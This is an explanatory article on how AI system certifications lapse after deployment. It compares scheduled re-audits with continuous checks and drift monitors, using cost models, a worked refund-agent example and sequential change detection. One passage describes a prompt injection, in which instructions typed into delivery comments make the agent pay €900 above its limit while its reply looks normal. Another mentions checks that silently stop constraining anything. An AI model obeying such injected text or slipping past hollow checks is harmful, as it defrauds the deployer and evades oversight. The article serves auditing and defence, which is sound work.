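# Scheduled re-audits and continuous checking of AI systems whose certification lapses after deployment

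## What a certification of an AI system promises, and how it lapses

A certification of an AI system is a dated statement by an assessor that a specified system met a stated requirement under stated conditions. The requirement may concern accuracy, fairness, safety or security. Inspectors have long issued such statements for lifts, boilers and weighing scales, which change little after inspection, but an AI system may change more. The model's supplier can alter or replace it, the business using the system can rewrite its instructions, and users can start making requests that nobody tested. The certification then *lapses*, meaning that it is no longer true of the system in use, even if nobody notices.

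Organisations can respond to a lapsed certification in two main ways. They can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, or they can treat every interaction with the system as possibly uncertified and check as they go. The choice depends first on what the certification promised, and then on what each method costs, what it can detect and how much of that promise it restores.

### Who assesses what

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes three parties to an assessment: the company that offers the system and commissions the work, the assessor, and the customers who use the result to settle their doubts. The assessment usually follows the sequence in ISO/IEC 17000, an international standard. The assessor selects the system and the procedures, gathers evidence by testing, reading documents and interviewing staff, then reviews that evidence and decides whether to attest that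 the system conforms. The last stage, surveillance, repeats the assessment to keep the attestation valid. Re-audits and continuous checks are both forms of surveillance.

The assessor may be the company's own audit department, but customers have reason to prefer an outsider. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that other industries have had poor experience with companies "checking their own homework". They also note that publishing more information would not be enough, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, Srivastava (2026) grades the assessor's independence on a four-level scale. I0 is the team that built or runs the system, I1 is a separate team in the same reporting line, I2 is an internal function with its own reporting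 line, and I3 is an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. An outside auditor who hopes for the client's next contract may fall short of I3. Outsiders also tend to have less access to the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that internal teams typically have full access to a model and its training data, while external researchers can only send inputs and study the outputs.

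An assessor can examine a model or a whole system, and a conclusion about one does not carry over to the other. Srivastava defines a *configured system* as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, memory, controls and operating context. A model that behaves acceptably alone can exceed its authority once it has a payment tool and takes in text from strangers. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole by a part an abstraction error, and they would also assess the developer's computing hardware and how the developer makes safety decisions.

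In an example adapted from one Srivastava invented, a retailer builds a refund agent on a language model rented from a provider, the company that trains and serves the model. The retailer reaches the model by sending requests to a named identifier. As the *deployer*, the retailer adds written instructions, access to order records and a tool that pays out money. The agent may refund up to €100 for goods that arrived damaged; every other request goes to an employee. On 1 March an assessor runs 299 scripted conversations in which a customer asks for a refund that the rules exclude, either because the sum is too large or because the goods arrived undamaged. The agent pays none of these refunds.

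An agent that passes 299 trials without a failure may still fail sometimes, but the result puts an upper bound on how often. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − *c* and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*) at confidence *c*. For 299 clean trials and 95% confidence, the bound is just under 0.01. The assessor can therefore certify with 95% confidence that on 1 March this configuration paid fewer than 1 in 100 improper requests. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the requests the agent meets in use, and the second assumption can fail even if the agent doesn't change.

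A certification is a claim about an AI system on a particular date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) describes an audit result for a rented model as "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", and calls the length of time for which the result still correctly describes the model behind the identifier its *temporal validity*. A statement about the system on 1 March remains true of that date, but customers need to know whether it also holds today, and it may not. Some laws and standards prescribe an expiry date on the certificate, but this date doesn't show when the certification lapses, because it can lapse the day after it is issued or remain accurate past its printed term.

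### The four parts of the guarantee

People who rely on a certification get four things from it. The first is *bounded behaviour*: under the stated conditions, improper refunds stay below the stated ceiling. The second is *continuity*: the system in use is the one the assessor tested. The third is *independent judgement*: someone with no stake in the answer reached it. The fourth is *permission to rely* on the system without checking it oneself. This is the economic point of certification, since one assessor does the testing and the retailer's customers, bank and insurer do not have to.

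These parts can fail separately. Suppose the provider replaces the model with a successor that handles refunds just as strictly. Behaviour stays within the bound, but continuity is broken, and nobody has evidence for the bound until someone tests again. The certification has lapsed, although no money has been lost. If the agent stays the same and a new kind of customer arrives, continuity holds, but behaviour may no longer stay within the bound. The retailer could respond by testing the agent every night, and might then know that improper refunds are rare. But its own tests would not provide an independent judgement, and the retailer would no longer be relying on the agent without checking it.

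### How a certification lapses

Brecker and colleagues classify changes to AI systems as happening by accident, through updates or by design. For noticing a lapse, it is more useful to ask who or what changed, because that largely determines whether the deployer can see it.

The provider can cause a lapse in two ways. One is *version drift*, in which the provider changes how it serves a model while the identifier still denotes the same model. A model's replies depend on more than its weights, the numbers that training produces. In *Model IDs and versioning*, a page of its developer documentation, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights behind each identifier fixed, but not the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, or the sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into words. Anthropic says updates to these parts occasionally produce minor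 differences in behaviour. A "pinned" identifier, one that always denotes the same version, therefore protects a deployer against new weights but not against these other changes. For example, the refund agent's provider might install a stricter safety filter that removes some customers' photographs before they reach the model, after which the agent approves claims on the written description alone.

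The retailer would see almost nothing of this. Facchini, who read the documentation and contracts of six firms, found that providers acknowledge version drift but rarely say when it happens. One exception is Anthropic's redeployment of its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI offers a partial signal through a response field called the system fingerprint, which its developer guide *Advanced usage* presents as a way to track changes on OpenAI's side. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the value identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration, and updates to that configuration may happen "a few times a year". A retailer that logs the fingerprint can learn that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the agent still keeps to €100. The value also changes whenever the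 retailer alters its own request settings.

In *product drift*, the provider replaces, redirects or withdraws the model behind an identifier. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model for general use. If the refund agent ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model that no assessor had tested in that role has been deciding refunds since then. Google recorded the switch in its public changelog. Facchini found that other providers that disclose product drift also publish its date on a web page, but leave no trace of it in the model's response. A withdrawal is harder to miss than a redirect, because the retailer's software stops working. Product drift is plainest with aliases, which are general names that providers repoint at newer models. Google moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to a different model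 in January 2026 and again in May. If a retailer certifies an agent under such an alias, the certification covers only the model that the alias pointed to that day.

A retailer that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines isn't affected by either form of drift, because it decides when the model changes.

The remaining changes are the deployer's own, which it can in principle see. The retailer's marketing team rewrites the instructions so that the agent is generous to loyal customers. Another team adds a tool that issues vouchers, which the €100 limit does not cover. Each edit looks small, and the people who make it may not know that a certification depends on the old wording. Some systems also change without being edited. If the agent stores notes from past conversations and uses them later, every conversation alters the configured system. Brecker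 and colleagues stress that systems that learn in operation are meant to change, and that typically no person steers the change.

A certification can lapse even if the system does not change, because its users or data may. Brecker and colleagues describe a model that the grocery-delivery firm Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed what people bought. In December, the refund agent might receive claims from people who were given the goods as presents and cannot say what condition they arrived in. None of the assessor's 299 conversations included such a claim, so the bound would no longer describe the agent's work. Opening a shop in another country could have the same effect. The retailer can detect such a shift by comparing its transcripts with the assessor's tests. It is harder to judge whether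 the agent handled the new claims properly because, as Vadlamani and colleagues observe, the correct answers for a deployed system may arrive late or not at all.

New attacks are changed inputs too, but someone designs them to break the system. In Srivastava's example, the agent retrieves untrusted text containing instructions that trigger a refund above the limit. A customer could type such instructions into an order's delivery comments and collect €900. The agent's written reply may look ordinary, so an employee who reads only the replies will miss an attack that is visible in the payment log. Whether this counts as a lapse depends on the wording of the certification. If it covered only the attacks that the assessor tried, the conditions have changed and it has lapsed. If it guaranteed that no text could override the limit, it was already false on 1 March, so it did not lapse. The same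 applies to a rare but innocent request that the tests missed.

Finally, the requirement can change. In September the retailer lowers the limit to €50, and the agent, working exactly as before, now pays too much. The old finding is still accurate, but it doesn't show whether the agent meets the new limit. A deployer can normally anticipate this, since the new rule is either its own or public. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, shows how much a verdict depends on the choice of requirement. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that the tool's false positives fell unequally on Black defendants, and the developer replied that the tool satisfied another definition of fairness, calibration across groups.

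### Two responses to a lapse

The *exposure window* is the time between a lapse and its discovery or repair. During this window, people rely on a certification that is no longer true. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Researchers who repeatedly audited rented models have observed changes in service.

A *scheduled re-audit* repeats the assessment at fixed intervals, whether or not the system has changed. If the retailer's assessor returns every 1 March and the provider redirects the model on 8 October, the retailer carries on as before for almost five months until the next audit can reveal the change.

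*Continuous checking* assumes that the certification may not hold for any given interaction. It covers two techniques. A *per-interaction check* tests one input, output or action and can block it. For the refund agent, this could be a few lines of code between the agent and the payment system that reject any sum above €100. Srivastava puts such a check on a server outside the model, so that it works whatever text the model produces. A *drift monitor* computes a statistic over many interactions and raises an alarm when behaviour departs from the certified level. The retailer might track the share of damage claims that the agent approves each week and compare it with the share that the assessor recorded.

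Suppose that after a change of model the agent starts to approve €95 claims for goods that were never damaged. Every payment passes the limit check, so the problem shows up only in the weekly share of approvals, after the money has been paid. The limit check would stop a single fraudulent payment of €900, which would hardly change the weekly share. The monitor also has to work with indirect evidence. Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as the statistical problem of detecting violations of a requirement from noisy and incomplete observations. The refund agent fits that description because the retailer learns whether an item was damaged only if and when the parcel comes back. A rising share of approvals may mean that the agent has become too lenient, or that a courier has been damaging parcels.

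Neither definition specifies who does the work. An outside assessor could in principle run continuous checks, given access to the retailer's live traffic, but Facchini notes that earlier proposals for continuous auditing place the checks inside the organisation that operates the system. Such checks rate I2 at best on Srivastava's scale, and I0 where the operating team checks itself. Some authors would instead use a *change-triggered re-audit*, a new audit that starts whenever the system or its conditions change. This works only if somebody notices the change or the provider announces it.

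## What each option costs: formal models and a worked example

An undetected lapse keeps costing money until someone finds it, but every audit also costs money, even when it finds nothing. Long before anyone certified an AI system, engineers faced this trade-off with equipment that can fail unnoticed. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the examples of a hospital's standby generator and a missile in storage. A failure in either stays hidden until someone tests the equipment or needs it. A lapse in the refund agent is similarly hard to notice, because the agent keeps answering customers as politely as before.

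### The inspection model

Suppose an organisation pays *A* for each audit and holds one every *T* years. Lapses occur at an average rate of *L* a year, and the chance of a lapse tomorrow doesn't depend on how long the certification has held. After a lapse, the system does harm worth *H* a year until the next audit. The audit finds the lapse, someone repairs the system at once, and the process starts again.

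Under these assumptions, the chance that no lapse has occurred by time *t* after an audit is exp(−*Lt*), so the chance that the certification has lapsed is 1 − exp(−*Lt*). Adding up this chance from 0 to *T* gives the expected time in a lapsed state during one interval, *T* − (1 − exp(−*LT*))/*L*. Dividing by *T* turns this into a share of the year, and multiplying by *H* turns the share into money. With audit fees of *A*/*T* a year, the total is:

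yearly cost = *A*/*T* + *H*[1 − (1 − exp(−*LT*))/(*LT*)]

This is the textbook's formula for the expected cost rate, with the price of replacing a failed unit set to zero.

If audits come much more often than lapses, *LT* is small, and a lapse is about equally likely to happen at any point between two audits. On average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, so the yearly cost is roughly *A*/*T* + *HLT*/2. Longer intervals reduce the audit fees but increase the harm. The total is lowest when the audit fees equal the cost of the harm, at *T* = √(2*A*/(*LH*)), where it is about √(2*ALH*).

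The exact best interval *T* solves 1 − (1 + *LT*)exp(−*LT*) = *AL*/*H*. The left side never reaches 1, so if *AL* is at least *H*, no interval solves the equation and the cheapest policy is never to audit. *An Alternative Approach for Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2008) proves a version that includes repairs: inspecting a machine pays only if its earnings over an average working life exceed the price of one inspection and one repair. For an AI system, the corresponding amount is *H*/*L*, the harm avoided while an average certification stays true. A chatbot that lapses once a year and then does $40,000 of harm a year does not justify a $50,000 audit on cost alone.

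The square-root rule also holds when reliability drifts gradually, as Zhang and Esposito (2026) show in *Reliability of AI Agents*. In their model, the variance of the firm's estimate of reliability grows by *q* each week after an evaluation, each unit of variance costs the firm κ a week, and an evaluation costs *c*. If sampling error is small, the best interval is √(2*c*/(κ*q*)). Continuous evaluation is the limiting case in which evaluations cost nothing or drift is infinitely fast. Zhang and Esposito also estimated how long evidence stays useful for an agent that conducts live job interviews. From 2,611 scored interviews, they found that it takes about five weeks for the uncertainty to grow as large as the biggest change they had seen from a software release. They call this figure imprecise because it rests on a few abrupt changes.

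### The refund agent on a schedule

The following figures for the refund agent are invented. An audit costs $50,000, and the agent lapses once a year on average. While lapsed, it does harm at a rate of $1.6 million a year, equivalent to paying one undeserved $96 refund in every 60 of its million yearly interactions. This rate is an average over all lapses, including those that do no harm.

| Interval between audits | Audit fees per year | Harm per year | Total per year |
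|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $50,000 | $589,000 | $639,000 |
| Six months | $100,000 | $341,000 | $441,000 |
| Three months | $200,000 | $184,000 | $384,000 |
| One month | $600,000 | $65,000 | $665,000 |

A lapse goes unnoticed for an average of seven months with annual audits and just under seven weeks with quarterly audits. Monthly audits remove most of the remaining harm but cost more than they save. The square-root rule gives an interval of √(100,000/1,600,000), or a quarter of a year. The exact optimum is 100 days, which costs $383,000 a year, only about $1,000 less than quarterly audits.

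A retailer can rarely know the lapse rate in advance, but a wrong estimate need not add much to the total cost. Suppose the retailer expects one lapse a year and audits quarterly, but the agent lapses four times a year. The total cost rises to $789,000, about 8% more than the $730,000 it would cost to use the best schedule for the true rate, an audit every 56 days. For an organisation with no estimate, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule, which keeps the worst possible cost as low as it can.

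The model can also be used to calculate the ratio of harm cost to audit cost at which a given interval is best. As an illustrative default, Srivastava suggests that authorisations expire after at most 90 days for systems in the top monitoring tier and at most 365 days for those in the lowest tiers. With one lapse a year, 90 days is the best interval if a year of undetected harm costs about 39 times as much as an audit, and 365 days is best if it costs about four times as much.

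Most quarterly audits would find nothing. The agent has an exp(−0.25), or 78%, chance of getting through three months without a lapse, so $156,000 of the $200,000 in yearly fees would pay for audits that lead to no repair. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) makes the same objection to scheduled retraining, which disturbs the model even when its data are stable. In its experiments, a method that continually adapted the model intervened in 80 to 85% of the steps at which the system was already safe, compared with 4 to 6% for a method that waited for an alarm. Unlike retraining, an audit leaves the system alone. A clean result also has a value that the formula leaves out, because it renews the customers' permission to rely on the agent.

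### Slow, fallible and fruitless audits

In the model, audit and repair are instant. If each repair instead takes two weeks after the audit that finds the lapse, and the agent keeps running meanwhile, the yearly cost of the quarterly schedule rises from $384,000 to about $424,000. The retailer could switch the agent off during repairs, but it would then pay employees to do the agent's work.

The model also assumes that every audit detects every lapse. If each audit had only an 80% chance of detecting a lapse, the quarterly schedule would cost $459,000. This figure assumes that a lapse missed in June has a fresh 80% chance of detection in September. An assessor who reruns the same 299 conversations has no such fresh chance. If the lapse comes from claims about presents, which those conversations omit, the agent will pass every later audit. The retailer then bears the full $1.6 million of harm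 a year and pays another $200,000 for audits that find nothing. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives exact schedules for tests that take time and sometimes fail, but no schedule can compensate for a test that never covers the fault.

Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation is worth nothing if repair cannot respond to the results, because the firm suffers the same failures and also pays for the evaluations. Repair can be difficult for a retailer that rents its model. If the provider has withdrawn the version that the assessor tested, the retailer has to adapt the agent to another model. If each repair cost $100,000, the quarterly schedule would cost about $88,000 more a year, but the best interval between audits would lengthen only from 100 to 103 days.

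The assumption of a constant lapse rate is harder to defend. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard that AI agents use to find and call outside tools. On a median day, 1.47% of the entries changed. If those changes had been spread randomly across entries, 35.8% of entries would have changed at least once within 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same entries kept changing. Three quarters of the entries Bharti observed at least ten times never changed in 89 days, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

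Bharti's figures are not lapse rates, because he measured edits to published entries, which need not alter how a tool behaves. But if certified agents differ as much in how often they lapse, a uniform schedule wastes money. Suppose a quarter of the agents in a group lapse four times a year and the rest never do, so the average is one lapse a year per agent. At the prices above, auditing all of them quarterly costs $347,000 per agent. Auditing only the unstable ones, every 56 days, costs $183,000 per agent when averaged across the whole group. The saving depends on knowing which agents are unstable, and past behaviour may be a poor guide. The 5% of entries that Bharti ranked highest by past changes included only about 20% of the known entries whose descriptions changed in the following period.

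### The price of continuous checking

Now suppose the retailer drops the schedule and checks all million interactions a year. At an assumed $0.05 a check, this costs $50,000. The check wrongly flags 1% of interactions, and each false flag takes $5 of an employee's time, which adds another $50,000. The retailer therefore pays $100,000 a year whether or not the agent lapses. When the agent has lapsed, the check blocks 80% of the harm, and any further cost depends on how the retailer responds to the lapse.

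If the operator only blocks what the check catches and never repairs the agent, the first lapse becomes permanent. The check then lets through 20% of $1.6 million, or $320,000 a year. This brings the long-run total to $420,000, which is more than the quarterly schedule costs.

If the alarms instead lead the retailer to find each lapse, re-audit the agent and repair it within 0.02 years, about a week, the total falls to $155,000 a year. Each cycle consists of a year of valid certification on average and a week of lapse, so there are about 0.98 cycles a year (1/1.02). Each cycle costs the retailer $50,000 for the re-audit and $6,400 in harm, which comes to about $55,000 a year on top of the fixed $100,000.

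This low figure depends on telling lapses from false alarms. The check raises 10,000 false alarms a year, while only about one lapse occurs. An employee will clear most of the false alarms by glancing at a conversation, but a run of them may look like a real change in the agent. If five such runs a year each lead to a full re-audit, the total cost reaches $405,000 and the quarterly schedule is cheaper again.

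If the check can't detect the change, the retailer suffers the full $1.6 million of harm and still pays $100,000 for checking, $1.7 million in all. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds AI agents, describes how a working check can reach this state. A check becomes *stale* when it starts to reject legitimate work, which leads people to complain. It becomes *hollow* when the system changes around it so that the check still runs but no longer constrains anything, and this draws no complaints. The refund agent's limit check would become hollow if the agent gained the voucher tool, whose payouts the €100 limit doesn't cover. *Bounded Loops* predicts that hollowing is the more common fault and proposes testing this by replaying a fixed set of cases through a check as the surrounding software changes, to see whether it catches fewer of them.

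Continuous checking can therefore cost anywhere from $155,000 to $1.7 million for the same agent and the same check, depending on what changed and whether anyone responded. Adding an annual audit narrows this range. If the check works but nobody acts on its alarms, checking and annual audits together cost $268,000, less than quarterly audits alone. If the check cannot detect the change but the audit can, the two together cost $739,000, compared with $1.7 million for checking alone.

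Scheduled audits add more the longer a lapse would otherwise stay hidden, and they are worth most when a lapse produces no symptoms. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system that shows symptoms only some time after it fails, so either an inspection or the symptoms may reveal the failure first. The refund agent's symptoms are parcels that come back undamaged. If these exposed every lapse after a month, the retailer could drop both the scheduled audits and the checks, re-audit and repair the agent after each discovery, and pay about $169,000 a year.

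### How costs grow with volume

One audit covers all of a system's users, so its price need not rise with the number of interactions, but the harm from a lapse usually does. If *H* is proportional to volume, the square-root rule implies that the best interval between audits shrinks with the square root of volume, while the total cost grows with it. With four times as many customers, audits should happen twice as often, and the total cost about doubles. A per-interaction check has to be paid for at every interaction, and the harm it misses grows at the same pace, so its cost rises almost in proportion to volume.

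| Interactions per year | Best audit interval | Cost of best schedule | Checks, each lapse repaired in about a week | Checks, lapses never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 days | $383,000 | $155,000 | $420,000 |
| 10 million | 30 days | $1.25 million | $1.11 million | $4.2 million |
| 100 million | 9 days | $3.98 million | $10.7 million | $42 million |

With these prices, checking with prompt repair is cheaper up to about 13 million interactions a year, and the schedule is cheaper above that. The result for large systems needs care because it assumes instant audits, which are least plausible at that scale. No assessor could easily complete a full audit every nine days. At 100 million interactions, a lapsed agent does $160 million of harm a year, so each two-week wait for a repair costs over $6 million.

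The price per check may also fall with volume, and a large operator can run a drift monitor on a sample of interactions instead of checking them all. The sample size needed to detect a given change in the approval rate hardly depends on how many customers the retailer has, so the monitor's cost can stay nearly the same as that number grows. Harm still continues until the monitor raises an alarm and someone responds.

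### Discounting a certification by its age

Some proposals let a certification lose value gradually between audits. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes a market in which AI agents must pass tests to earn permissions such as a spending limit. Each test yields a score between 0 and 1, and the weakest score determines the agent's tier of permissions. As the certification ages, Baxi multiplies the scores by exp(−λ × age), where λ is a chosen rate of decay. When a discounted score drops below the threshold for a tier, the agent needs a new audit to keep that tier. Any change to the agent's weights or architecture cancels the certification at once, so the discount only has to cover changes this rule misses.

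If λ equals the lapse rate, the discount is the chance that no lapse has yet occurred, the same exp(−*Lt*) as in the inspection model. Multiplying a score by this chance is harder to justify, because the product is the agent's expected score only if every lapsed agent would score zero. An agent that scored 0.9 might still score 0.85 after its provider changed the model. The discounted score reflects declining confidence in an old result, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement of the agent.

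Exponential decay is fastest at the start. With λ at one a year, a certification loses 8.0% of its original value in the first month and 3.2% in the twelfth. Baxi, however, describes the decay as "initially slow" and then accelerating, which would suit a system whose lapse rate rises with age. For such systems, *Inspection Policies* recommends audits that come closer together. In one of its examples, the first check comes after 206 units of time, the second after another 102 and the third after another 85. The general rule, derived by treating checks as a continuous flow, is to inspect at a frequency proportional to the square root of the current lapse rate.

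The exponential model assumes a constant lapse rate, but the rate for AI systems could rise or fall over time. A rented model with a known retirement date becomes more likely to lapse as the date approaches. Bharti's registry entries show the reverse pattern, since most of those that changed did so early. A constant rate fitted to his first 30 days of data predicts that 31% of entries would have changed after 89 days, but he measured about 19%.

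Combining the discount with a threshold also produces odd expiry dates. Suppose a tier requires a score of 0.8 and λ is again one per year. An agent that scored 0.81 loses the tier in less than five days, one that scored 0.9 in 43 days, and one with a perfect score in 81. The interval depends on the agent's margin over the threshold. It reflects the price of an audit and the harm from a lapse only if whoever sets λ and the threshold takes them into account.

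*The Verification Tax* (2026) derives an expiry date differently, by assuming that calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, can change by at most a fixed amount per month. A verification then stays valid until the greatest possible drift reaches its tolerance. With assumed drift rates, it lasts two months for a medical system and 17 hours for a financial trading system. Before the deadline, the user has a guarantee instead of a declining probability. But the guarantee needs a limit on the speed of drift, and a provider that redirects an identifier to another model can exceed any such limit overnight. The amount of data needed to keep a verification permanently valid also grows with the inverse fourth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as much data.

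Baxi adds random spot-audits to the discount. At each time step, the chance of an audit is 1 − exp(−μ × time since the last one), where μ sets the intensity. The frequency of audits depends heavily on the length of a step, which Baxi leaves open. If μ is one per year, an agent faces an audit about every 24 days on average with daily steps and about every five days with hourly steps. At $50,000 per audit, even daily steps would cost the retailer over $760,000 a year, so the formula is affordable only with much cheaper tests or a far smaller μ.

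A simpler random scheme would keep the chance of an audit constant from day to day. Four random audits a year on average would cost the retailer $520,000 in fees and harm, compared with $384,000 for four at regular intervals, because some gaps between random audits are long. The extra $136,000 may be worth paying if the retailer would otherwise prepare for the assessor's visit, because it could not predict when a random audit would happen.

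The discount is more useful when it limits what an agent may do. Baxi proves, under idealised assumptions and without an empirical test, that an agent's possible losses shrink as its certification ages, because its spending ceiling falls with its tier. The retailer could do the same by lowering the refund limit as exp(−age), with age in years, from €100 on the day of the audit to €37 a year later. If harm is proportional to the limit, this would reduce the yearly cost of annual audits, including fees and harm, from $639,000 to $370,000, slightly less than the cost of quarterly audits with a fixed limit. These figures exclude the wages of employees who would have to handle genuine claims above the falling limit.

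## What each option can guarantee in theory

The cost comparison was based on the assumptions that an audit detects a lapse and that a check blocks a fixed share of the harm. How far these assumptions can hold depends on the part of the guarantee. Statistical theory sets fairly exact limits for bounded behaviour, while the other three parts depend more on who has access to the system and who relies on whom.

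### Bounded behaviour on the day of the audit

A test without failures can't rule out a small failure rate, however long it runs. The refund agent's 299 clean trials put its rate of improper refunds below 1% at 95% confidence. For small rates, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so making it ten times tighter takes ten times as many trials. Srivastava calculates that an assessor needs 2,995 clean trials to show a rate below 0.1%.

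Sixty clean trials can't support a claim that the agent pays fewer than 1 in 100 improper requests. Srivastava gives an upper bound of 6.0% for that many trials, which is the top of a two-sided 95% interval. The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the bound is 1 − 0.025^(1/60). The formula behind the 299 trials allows the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end and would give 4.9%, which is still too high. Srivastava's method requires the assessor to fix the ceiling before testing and to record the claim as "unresolved" if the upper bound lies above it.

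A bound on the failure rate also does not by itself limit the number of failures. If customers make 100,000 improper requests a year, a rate just under 1% means almost 1,000 improper refunds.

Repeating a zero-failure test also makes a good system more likely to fail at least once. An agent that pays 1 in 1,000 improper requests has an error rate one-tenth of its certified ceiling, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Over four quarterly audits, its chance of failing at least one audit rises to 70%. A larger test that tolerates a few failures is fairer. With 628 trials and at most two failures, the assessor can claim the same 1% bound, and the good agent has only a 10% chance of failing any of the four audits. The assessor has to choose this rule in advance, since extending a test after a bad result would invalidate the stated confidence.

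Each bound describes the system on the audit date only. Clean tests in March and June guarantee nothing about April. Pooling four quarterly tests into 1,196 trials would tighten the bound to 0.25%, but pooling is valid only if the agent stayed the same all year, which the later audits were meant to check. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) concludes that a finite assessment cannot rule out an adversary who waits until after certification to act, so assurance about later behaviour requires continued observation or limits on later interference.

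### How quickly a drift monitor can detect a lapse

A drift monitor observes the system between audits. The relevant theory is *sequential change detection*, in which observations arrive one by one and their distribution changes at an unknown time. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

Comparing the retailer's weekly share of approved claims with a fixed limit is a simple form of monitoring called a Shewhart chart. According to Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, this type of chart gives the best chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens. But it ignores earlier observations, so a small rise could last for months without any week's share crossing the limit. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page instead proposed a running score, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM.

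Suppose that at certification the agent decides 2% of requests wrongly, counting both wrongly refused and wrongly paid claims, and that a change of model raises this to 4.6%. After each decision, the monitor adds to its score the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability at a 4.6% error rate and its probability at 2%. A wrong decision adds ln(0.046/0.02), or 0.83, and a correct one subtracts 0.027. The monitor resets the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. One wrong decision offsets about 31 correct ones, so the score tends to fall when the error rate is below 3.1% and rise when it is above that.

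A low threshold gives quick alarms but more false ones. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated this trade as a problem of optimal stopping. In his formulation, the best procedure has the shortest average delay in the worst case, among all procedures that keep false alarms below a given rate. He showed that Page's CUSUM approaches this optimum as false alarms become rare. The delay is then roughly

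delay = ln(1/α)/*D*

where α is the number of false alarms per observation and *D* is the average amount by which each observation raises the score after the change. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For a failure rate that rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it equals *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)].

For a rise from 2% to 4.6%, *D* is 0.0127. If the retailer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 labelled interactions, ln(1/α) is 11.5 and the delay is roughly 900 labelled interactions. This figure is cautious because it assumes a threshold of 11.5, at which false alarms would occur only about once in 10 million interactions. If the retailer lowers the threshold until false alarms average exactly one in 100,000, the delay is about 465 by a finer approximation, which also gives the other rows below.

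| Labelled interactions per false alarm | Average delay in detecting a rise from 2% to 4.6% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 465 |
| 1,000,000 | 645 |

Once false alarms are rare, making them ten times rarer adds only about 180 interactions to the detection delay. The size of the change affects the delay far more. By the cautious formula, a monitor designed to detect a jump from 2% to 20% would do so after about 40 labelled interactions, but one designed to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5% would need about 19,500.

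If the retailer labelled all of its million interactions a year, one false alarm per 100,000 interactions would mean ten a year. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) describes a method that instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without assuming any particular distribution for the data. In return, its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so a lapse in the third year takes somewhat longer to detect than one in the first month.

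*Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) analyses charts that keep monitoring after an alarm and can also signal a return to normal, which would be useful if a provider reversed a faulty update without announcing it.

### Why the monitor needs labels

All these delays are measured in *labelled* interactions, meaning those for which somebody has established whether the agent decided correctly. At a million interactions a year, the agent handles 900 in about eight hours. But if an employee investigates 20 decisions a day, labelling 900 takes 45 days. By then the agent has handled over 120,000 interactions and made about 3,200 more mistakes than it would have at the certified rate. If a label also depends on a parcel coming back, the shipping time adds to the delay.

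Labels can be wrong as well as late. If the employee mislabels 5% of decisions in each direction, the measured rate rises from 6.8% to 9.1% instead of from 2% to 4.6%, and the delay under the cautious formula grows from about 900 labels to about 2,900. An automated judge could supply more labels at lower cost, but an unnoticed change in the judge would look the same as a change in the agent.

A CUSUM also treats the certified failure rate as known, although a finite audit only estimates it. If the assessor finds 20 wrong decisions in 1,000 trials, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate was 3% all along, a monitor tuned to 2% would raise an alarm about once every 2,700 interactions instead of once every 100,000, even though the agent had not changed.

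*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) avoids this assumption. After each new observation, its method uses Fisher's exact test to compare the failures before and after every earlier point at which the rate might have changed. In the paper's simulations, the method performed comparably to a CUSUM given both rates. However, it compares a certified agent with its own past, so if the agent had already lapsed when monitoring began, its later behaviour would look stable.

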